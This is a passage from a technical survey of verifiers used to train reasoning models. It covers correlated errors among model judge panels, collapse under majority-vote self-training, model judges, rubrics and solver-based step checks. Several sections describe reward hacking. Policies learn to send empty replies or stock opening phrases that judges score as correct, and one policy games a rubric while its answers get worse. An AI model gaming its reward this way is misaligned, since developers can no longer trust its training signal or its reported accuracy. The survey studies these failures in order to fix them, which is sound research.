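rStar used its check only to choose answers at inference, when a finished model is answering questions, and the team trained nothing on the results. The two uses need different things from a check. At inference, rStar has to answer every question, and rejecting a right trajectory does little harm if another with the same answer passes. A developer who is building a training set can skip a question, but needs the trajectories that pass to be right.

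The rStar paper doesn't report what share of the kept trajectories are right. Its final accuracy doesn't measure this, because that also depends on how the first model chooses among those trajectories.

By a rough estimate from the formula, Phi3-mini's check would keep about 407 right and 131 wrong trajectories out of 1,000 from LLaMA3-8B on StrategyQA, so 24% of the training set would have wrong answers. Requiring three independent checks of the same quality would leave 165 right and 17 wrong. This would cut the share of wrong answers to about 10% but discard more than four-fifths of the trajectories. Three completions by the same model would not be independent, so the real share of wrong answers would be higher.

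The search also takes a lot of computation. LLaMA2-7B needed about 167 model calls and 367,000 tokens per GSM8K question, and 32 rollouts for the whole test set took about four and a half days on one A100 processor. At that rate, searching 747,000 questions, as many as rStar-Math used, would take one processor about seven years. A large developer could use many processors, and newer ones are faster, but no one would have checked the answers in the resulting trajectories.

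## Models that make the same mistakes: judge panels and training on majority votes

The estimates for rStar treated two models' mistakes as independent. If models tend to fail on the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence, and adding more models helps less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured this tendency in nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven companies. In the main task, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A model acting as a judge does much the same when it labels an inference in a prose argument.

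A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The nine models were individually right on 64% to 72% of the pairs. If they had made mistakes independently at the same rates, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, 0.2 points better than the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent.

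### What nine votes are worth

For every two models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same pairs and 0 if knowing where one fails doesn't help to predict where the other will. The average correlation *c* was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes,

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*],

where *k* is the number of judges. The average of *k* correlated votes varies by chance as much as the average of *n* independent ones. For this panel, *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges would already give 1.95. However many models with this correlation join the panel, *n* can't exceed 1/*c*, or about 2.6.

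Suppose two models are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, and a developer keeps the answers on which they agree as training labels. A correlation of *c* between their errors adds 0.7 × 0.3 × *c* to the probability that both are right, and the same amount to the probability that both are wrong.

| Error correlation | Both right, per 1,000 questions | Both wrong, per 1,000 questions | Share of agreed answers that are right |
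|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 90 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 532 | 132 | 80.1% |
| 0.4 | 574 | 174 | 76.7% |
| 0.6 | 616 | 216 | 74.0% |
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the number of wrong labels nearly doubles. The models also agree more often, on 748 questions instead of 580, so a high agreement rate can be a sign of worse labels.

Agreement is still useful as a filter for developers who can discard two-thirds of their data. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those labels were right, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all pairs. But the 9.1% error rate is still far above the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges made independent errors.

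### Why different models fail together

Some questions are hard for every model, so the models' errors are correlated even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the pairs by how much the human labellers had disagreed, but difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of labellers chose the same label, the panel had 2.67 effective votes. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard.

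The models also tended to make the same mistake of labeling pairs "contradiction". On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, 51% of the errors were wrong "contradiction" labels, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs. These errors may come from applying the labels differently from most people, rather than from misunderstanding the sentences. Rewording the instructions barely changed the number of effective votes, and having the models reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

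Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a commonsense task where the judge picks the better of two explanations of a short story, the panel had 2.48 effective votes. It was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the best single model. But a developer needs some trusted labels to find out which model is best, and without them, a vote at least avoids relying on a single bad model.

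Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found shared mistakes across many more models. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

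Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, and so were accurate models from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to share a mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes.

Kohli's correlation measures how much models tend to fail on the same questions, and the 60% is how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Both make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If two models are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, 94.2% of the answers they agree on are right. That share falls to 90.1% if they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, and to 84.6% if their errors also have a correlation of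 0.4. The share is about the same for two independent models with 70% accuracy on yes/no questions.

### Replacing a judge with a test run

A check that isn't a language model should fail for different reasons than the models do. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had a panel of seven models judge 3,241 programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems without running them, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests. Programs that passed the full set of tests counted as correct.

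Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3% when Shu picked the replaced judge at random, although the number of effective votes hardly changed, from 2.61 to 2.57. A developer who looked only at effective votes would have concluded that the test run was useless. Accuracy reached 85.6% when the replaced judge always came from the majority side. All of the gain came from the 16% of programs on which the models had split 4–3, because changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. About two-thirds of the panel's mistakes had larger majorities, so the new vote couldn't correct them.

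The partial tests alone reached 87.6% accuracy, higher than any panel that included them. But this comparison favours the tests because they came from the set used to define correctness, so they could never reject a correct program. Accuracy is also a poor measure because accepting every program would have scored 80.4%, the share that were correct.

For training data, the share of accepted programs that are correct matters more. The partial tests accepted about 63% of the wrong programs, while the error rates in the paper imply that the panel accepted about 42%. About 90% of the programs the panel accepted were therefore correct, compared with 87% for the tests, but the panel also rejected about 12% of the correct programs. Requiring a program to pass both checks would keep every correct program the panel accepted and could remove some of the wrong ones.

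### Judging stronger writers

A panel's error rates also depend on which model wrote the solutions. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, a judge without a reference answer caught 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. The same trend appeared in general knowledge and natural-language reasoning.

This matters in training because the policy is supposed to get stronger. Suppose it improves from 60% right to 80% right while the judge's rate of catching errors falls from 68% to 17%. For every 1,000 attempts, the judge would miss 128 of the 400 wrong ones at first and 166 of the 200 wrong ones later. The policy would make half as many mistakes, but more of them would get into the training data. Zhou and colleagues compared different writers rather than stages in the training of one policy, so the real change during training may be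 smaller.

A better judge doesn't necessarily solve this. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o improved the accepted pool only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, because both missed most of the errors. Judges helped most when weaker models wrote the solutions. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut Gemma2-9B's lag behind Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

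Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. They found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because a right answer counts as wrong wherever the judging model is mistaken.

### Training on the policy's own votes

A developer can also do without a second model and train the policy on a vote among its own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method, test-time reinforcement learning, in *TTRL* to train models on benchmark questions without using the benchmarks' answers. The policy writes 64 responses to each question, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Each response gets a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and 32 of the responses go into training. Voting takes little extra compute, because reinforcement learning needs many responses per question anyway.

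The method worked well in short runs on small sets of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and on MATH the model did almost as well as when it was trained on the true answers. It also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. On another contest set, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial majority vote, so it had learned to do more than repeat its first votes.

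Some of these gains may come from shorter responses rather than better reasoning. On the easiest MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so before training, the model may often have reached it without giving an answer. The memorisation of MATH questions described earlier is another reason for caution with this family of models.

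### How wrong labels can give right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of responses on average.

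Suppose the right answer is 25. Of the 64 responses, 10 give 30, 4 give 25, and the other 50 give various other numbers. The label is the most common answer, 30. The 10 responses that give 30 are wrongly given a reward of 1, and the 4 that give 25 are wrongly given 0, but the other 50 correctly get 0. So 78% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. In the example, every response with a positive reward is wrong. Each of these has an advantage of about +2.3, while every other response, including the right ones, gets about −0.4, so training on this question favours the wrong answer. Only about 13% of the model's responses were right to begin with, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the policy nothing. Questions where the majority is right still provide a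 useful signal, and where the majority is wrong, scattered answers limit how many wrong responses training reinforces.

Yes/no questions remove this protection. If the majority answer is wrong, every wrong response matches it and gets a reward of 1, while every right response gets 0. Each advantage therefore has the same size but the opposite sign to the one the true answer would have given. If 37% of labels were right and every question had the same number of responses, only 37% of rewards would be right.

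The method helped less on multiple-choice questions, which fall between the two cases. Across six models, scores on the four-option science questions in GPQA changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, while the same models gained 5.4 to 27.3 points on AIME 2024. The models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

Taking more samples corrects only some wrong majorities. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the policy's most probable answer is wrong from cases where a small sample happens to favour a less probable answer. If a policy answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among 9 samples is wrong 27% of the time, and a vote among 65 about 5%. If it answers correctly only 40% of the time, going from 9 to 65 samples raises the chance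 of a wrong majority from 73% to about 95%.

### Why long runs collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does over many updates. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives its majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward at each step, the new probability would be

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / [*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*],

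where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 40% would become 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller, but they push in the same direction, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell. The team also tried many settings and four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

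A policy trained on its own majority votes can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Once all its responses to a question agree, every advantage is zero, so training on that question can no longer correct a wrong answer.

Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the initial majority answer was confidently wrong, and scores on two other sets of contest problems still improved. So part of the early gain doesn't depend on correct labels, and a rising test score is poor evidence that the votes are accurate.

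Average accuracy can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolvable and only 0.7% went the other way, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. They cite another study in which the accuracy of the policy's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

### Repair by outside checks

Many later methods try to make the votes more reliable, for example by filtering out the policy's low-confidence answers. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of them still depend on how often an answer appears. Counting answers can't help when the policy is confidently wrong.

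Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, showed that wrong labels are the main cause of the collapse. When they removed the problems with wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable. A developer without an answer key can't directly tell which problems to remove, so the researchers looked for an effective way to use a limited number of true answers.

A true answer is most useful when the majority is wrong but some responses are right, because it changes the correct responses' advantages from negative to positive. If no response is right, every response gets a reward of 0, so the policy is no longer trained toward the wrong answer but learns nothing from the problem. The team's method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which case applies. It obtains true answers for the 20% of problems where they should change the training signal most, keeps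 the majority labels that look reliable, and drops the remaining problems.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
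| CARE, with true answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True answers for a random 20% of problems made almost no difference, because wrong majority votes remained among the rest. Training on the 20% alone worked better than adding majority votes for the other problems. A developer with a few trusted labels may therefore do better to discard the votes than to mix them in unfiltered. CARE's advantage comes partly from this filtering, as well as from how it chooses which problems get true answers. CARE also beat majority-vote training on logic puzzles, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on commonsense questions.

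In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote proposes an answer, and the policy is rewarded for it only if a system can prove the answer in Lean. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, the method discards the majority answer and uses a fallback reward that averages zero. For one model, Gupta and Joshi report an average score within 0.2 points of the score from training on true answers. The outside check helped but was imperfect, since 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, as noted in the earlier discussion of formal proof. It also needs questions that a model can translate into formal statements, which rules out most commonsense questions.

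An unreliable verifier can still improve training on majority votes if it only changes how much each vote counts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that weighted votes using a tool-based verifier, although only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. This weighting beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made the results worse.

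## Model judges given a reference answer, a checklist or a logic checker

Developers can use majority votes when they have no answer key. When they do have one, they still have to decide whether the policy's answer matches it, and outside mathematics a program often can't tell. For example, if the answer key gives the work done in pushing a box as 4.9 J and the policy answers 4.9 N·m, a checker that compares the text marks the answer wrong, even though the two units are equivalent.

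*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers. The first mostly compares text, and the other two also interpret mathematical notation. They accepted 86%, 92% and 93% of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers to mathematics questions, but only 35%, 58% and 47% of its correct answers to a general set that includes physics and finance. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. At least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, so nearly all their errors were rejections of correct answers.

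In reinforcement learning, these mistakes train the policy to avoid right answers, although it can partly compensate by learning to write answers in the form the checker expects. How often a checker makes them also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same correct answers, all reworded from the reference, and found acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2%.

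### General-Reasoner: a small model compares the answers

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rules with a small language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't read the policy's reasoning, so it produces an outcome label.

The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million items from educational sites and question-and-answer forums. The team returned to the original web pages and kept questions with a clear human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out about a million with short, checkable answers. The team removed mathematics below university level because mathematics made up too much of the set. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried each question eight times, and the team dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. Like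 the filter in rStar2-Agent, this removes many faulty reference answers along with some questions that are merely hard. About 230,000 questions remained.

The judge has 1.5 billion parameters, so it is small enough to run throughout training. Ma and colleagues trained it on Gemini 2.0's answers and its judgments of those answers. The judge writes a short comparison before giving its verdict. In one example, the reference is 1/*y* = −*x*² + *Cx* and the policy's answer is *y* = 1/(*Cx* − *x*²). The judge inverts the first equation, finds that the two match and accepts the answer.

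The judge accepted 78.7% of 50,000 answers that Gemini had ruled correct, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The sample contained no answers that Gemini had rejected, so this comparison can't show how often either one accepts wrong answers. It also measures agreement with Gemini, which supplied the judge's training labels.

Ma and colleagues then trained several base models using the judge's verdicts as the reward. The table gives their MMLU-Pro scores before and after training.

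| Subject | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67.8 → 81.6 | 58.9 → 75.5 | 77.4 → 86.5 |
| Chemistry | 59.6 → 69.9 | 45.1 → 62.1 | 67.3 → 76.4 |
| Physics | 58.1 → 70.0 | 50.0 → 62.4 | 68.7 → 76.1 |
| Economics | 58.5 → 71.1 | 57.1 → 67.2 | 74.4 → 78.7 |
| Philosophy | 33.1 → 48.9 | 34.9 → 44.3 | 53.5 → 58.3 |
| History | 34.4 → 47.8 | 39.1 → 47.0 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
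| Law | 26.0 → 29.2 | 25.5 → 32.1 | 33.2 → 39.9 |
| All subjects | 51.6 → 62.8 | 47.7 → 58.9 | 64.2 → 70.3 |

Every subject improved, but most of the improvement didn't depend on feedback about that subject. The 7-billion-parameter model still reached 56.9% on MMLU-Pro when the team trained it on the mathematics questions alone, a gain of 9.2 points compared with 11.2 from the full set. The other subjects mattered more on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 disciplines. Training on mathematics alone raised the base model's score there from 26.7% to 29.8%, while training on the full set raised it to 34.2%.

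The judge also made less difference to training than its acceptance rate would suggest. After 120 steps, Qwen3-4B scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the judge and 58.1% with the rule-based checker, so training with the checker produced about three-quarters of the gain achieved with the judge. However, the score with the checker levelled off at around step 60, while the score with the judge kept rising.

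Huang and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.4% to 41.4% with a rule-based checker, and to 45.0% when General-Reasoner's judge rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. The 3.6-point difference is about seven of the test's 198 questions. With a judge that Huang and colleagues had trained themselves, the score ended at 35.9%, lower than before training.

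### Judges that accept empty replies

Training had raised that judge's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on mathematics answers that the rules had failed to accept. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the policy began to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted, and the reward jumped while accuracy fell.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness in many judges, including general-purpose models not trained for the task. They submitted ten replies with no content, such as blanks and stock opening phrases, to judges that had the question and the reference answer. The questions came from three mathematics sets and two general ones.

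| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The last column matters most for training, because a policy needs only one reply that works. Tests on ordinary answers don't expose the problem. Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 94.3% of the answers in VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges, and its verdicts on ordinary responses closely matched people's (a kappa of 0.88).

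Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 WebInstruct questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the policy's responses were the same short phrase with no answer after it, but the judge scored the policy at about 90% accuracy.

One possible cause is that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the reply. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's instructions, the share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended general questions, the share fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question is also riskier there, because a judge often needs it to determine whether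 two answers written in words mean the same thing.

Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 labelled responses and added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten empty replies, although none of them appeared in the added data, and it agreed with people about as well as a judge trained without the extra examples. But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against it. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which similar retraining prevented collapse during reinforcement learning. Even so, a new search found replies that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

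Two other precautions may help. General-Reasoner gives a reward of −0.5 to any response without a recognisable final answer. This penalises a response that is only an opening phrase, but not one with meaningless text in place of the answer. Huang and colleagues also tried xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. In a mathematics training run, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of a reward based on GPT-4o's judgements, and the policy didn't learn to exploit xVerify.

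### Rubrics: marking an answer in parts

A single reference answer is less useful when a good response is an explanation with several parts. A developer can instead write a rubric and have a judge mark each criterion as met (*c* = 1) or not met (*c* = 0). If each criterion has a weight *w*, the reward is

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ).

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that matching a reference answer is the special case with one criterion.

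Suppose the question is what will happen to a full, sealed glass bottle of water left in a freezer overnight, and why. Response A says the bottle will probably crack because glass shatters by itself in the cold. Response B says it will probably crack because water expands as it freezes and the full bottle leaves no room. Response C repeats B and adds the false claim that the ice weighs more than the water did.

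| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that the bottle will probably crack | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that water expands as it freezes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that the full bottle leaves no room | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A check of the final answer would give all three responses full marks, while the rubric gives A only half. So rubrics can add information even when a question has a checkable answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining both kinds of reward did better than using either alone.

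The example also shows two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. If the judge mistakenly gave A credit for the second criterion, A's reward would rise to 0.8, and a better judge would fix that. But C gets full marks even from a judge that makes no mistakes, because no criterion covers false statements, and only a better rubric would fix that.

A rubric's quality depends partly on whether its writer has seen a reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Rubrics as Rewards* found that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, when reference answers had guided the rubrics, and 32.0 when they hadn't. So reference answers are useful even when a judge can't grade a response simply by matching it against them.

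Gupta and Joshi also describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues that measured the two kinds of error separately by comparing a weak judge's marks with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A false-positive rate of about 10% can produce figures like these if real progress is slow. Suppose a policy used to fail 100 criteria and now meets 15 of them. A judge with the weak medical judge's error rates would credit about 14 of those 15 and about 9 of the other 85, so 39% of the new credits would be wrong.

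A strong judge showed no such trend. But when judges compared whole responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to meet the written criteria, but its answers had become worse in ways the criteria didn't cover. Those preferences also came from models, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

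Another group of methods still uses a reference answer but has no judge. In VeriFree, the method introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), the policy writes its reasoning, and a program then computes the reward, which is the probability that the policy would continue with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "4.9 J" and the policy would write it 60% of the time after one piece of reasoning and 10% after another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.1.

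When only one wording is correct, this equals the average reward from sampling many answers and checking each for an exact match. It also has the weakness of exact matching. If the reference answer is "4.9 J" and the policy would write "4.9 J" 30% of the time and "4.9 N·m" 60%, it is right 90% of the time but gets a reward of 0.3. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly. Still, the paper reports that VeriFree matched or beat training with a model judge on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA, and used less computation.

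The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers get very low rewards. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.04. *RLPR* (2025) uses the average token probability instead, which in the same example falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. It trained on the non-mathematical questions from General-Reasoner. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions RLPR's reward separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model judge and 0.61 for rules.

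Methods that don't use a judge avoid the problem of a judge rewarding an empty reply, but they don't test the reasoning either. On a yes/no question, a bad argument that firmly reaches the correct answer gets a reward close to 1.

### VeriCoT: checking the steps with a solver

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks the steps themselves by combining a language model with a solver, a program that determines whether one logical statement follows from others. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates each step into a formula. The step passes if the solver finds that it follows from everything established so far, and fails if it contradicts an earlier statement.

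Often it does neither, because the step relies on something unstated. The language model then proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that contradict earlier statements and checks whether the step follows from the rest. If it still doesn't, the system marks the step as ungrounded. A trajectory passes only if every step does.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step says that he is at most 18. Nothing in the question gives his age, so the model supplies a premise:

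for every person *x* and year *y*, age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birth year(*x*).

The step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The conclusion follows from a document that says children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

Feng and colleagues say that the system would report a contradiction if the step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. With only this premise, it wouldn't report one, because being at most 15 is compatible with being at most 18. The step doesn't follow from the premise, so the system would look for another premise to support it.

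The team tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles with stated rules (ProofWriter), tax law (SARA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). The first two columns below come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its pass rates.

| Questions | Right answers, all trajectories | Right answers among those that pass | Right-answer trajectories that pass | Wrong-answer trajectories that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
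| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |

A pass is strong evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles, where the question states the facts and rules. It is hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, because trajectories with right and wrong answers pass at similar rates. Some trajectories with right answers may have been rightly rejected because they contain bad steps. The paper can't show how many, because it measures final answers and has no human labels for the steps.

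The pass rate can also rise without accuracy improving. When the model revised its failed trajectories using VeriCoT's feedback, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%.

VeriCoT had a modest effect as a filter for training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trajectories from Claude. The model scored 47.3% on ProofWriter and 78.5% on BioASQ when trained on random trajectories, and 51.1% and 79.7% when trained on trajectories that had passed VeriCoT's check. The filter needed no reference answers, which makes it useful where none exist.

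Its main limitation is that a solver can't tell whether a premise is true. Suppose a trajectory says that a penguin could leave an island by flying. The language model can supply the premise that all birds fly, and the step then follows:

for every *x*, if *x* is a bird then *x* can fly; a penguin is a bird; so a penguin can fly.

The deduction is valid, and nothing contradicts the premise unless the question mentions flightless birds. The search for missing premises makes such cases more likely, because its purpose is to find statements that would make the step follow. The REVEAL annotators found far more problems with facts than with inferences, so a solver checks the inferences in a commonsense argument, which go wrong less often than the facts.

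VeriCoT can use a language model to judge whether each premise is acceptable, in order to catch false ones. The judge approved 83.9% of the commonsense premises for the tax questions, 90.5% for the logic puzzles and 93.0% for the biomedical questions. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model that wrote a premise, it will approve the false premise. Even if 90% of the premises were true, an argument that needs five of them would have all five right only 59% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

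## What models learn from faulty feedback

Policies collapsed when they trained against judges that accept empty replies, and when they trained for long runs on their own majority votes. The weak MBPP tests, by contrast, inflated the reward without doing measurable harm. The difference depends less on the error rate than on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce.

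### Random errors and the quantity J

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong trajectory with probability *a* and rejects each right one with probability *b*, whatever else the trajectory contains. If the true reward *t* is 1 for a right trajectory and 0 for a wrong one, then

expected reward = *a* + *J* × *t*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

A wrong trajectory receives an average reward of *a*, and a right one receives *a* + *J*, which equals 1 − *b*. The usual training recipe subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the constant *a* and leaves the true difference between right and wrong, scaled by *J*.

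If *J* is positive, the verifier accepts correct trajectories at a higher rate than wrong ones, so correct trajectories get higher advantages on average and the policy improves. If *J* is zero, it accepts both at the same rate, and the reward gives no information about which trajectories are correct. If *J* is negative, it accepts wrong trajectories at a higher rate, and training makes the policy worse. *J* is positive exactly when the verifier's approval raises the odds that a trajectory is correct. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong trajectories and rejects 10% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.8, even on hard problems where most of the trajectories it accepts are wrong.

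Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast the policy should learn. In their simplest case, the share of wrong trajectories *w* changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where *t* is now training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can change the sign. With any positive *J*, the policy should therefore eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, only more slowly. There are two exceptions. If the policy never produces a right trajectory, *w* stays at 1. And if training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as many recipes do, progress stops at a level that depends on *J*.

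To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
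| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would have caught up. At a *J* of 0.3, false positives lowered performance by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. With only false negatives, the verifier rewards about 4% of programs at the start, all of them correct. With only false positives, it rewards about 74%, of which only 17% are correct. Rewards vary more in the false-positive case, so σ is larger and the formula predicts slower learning.

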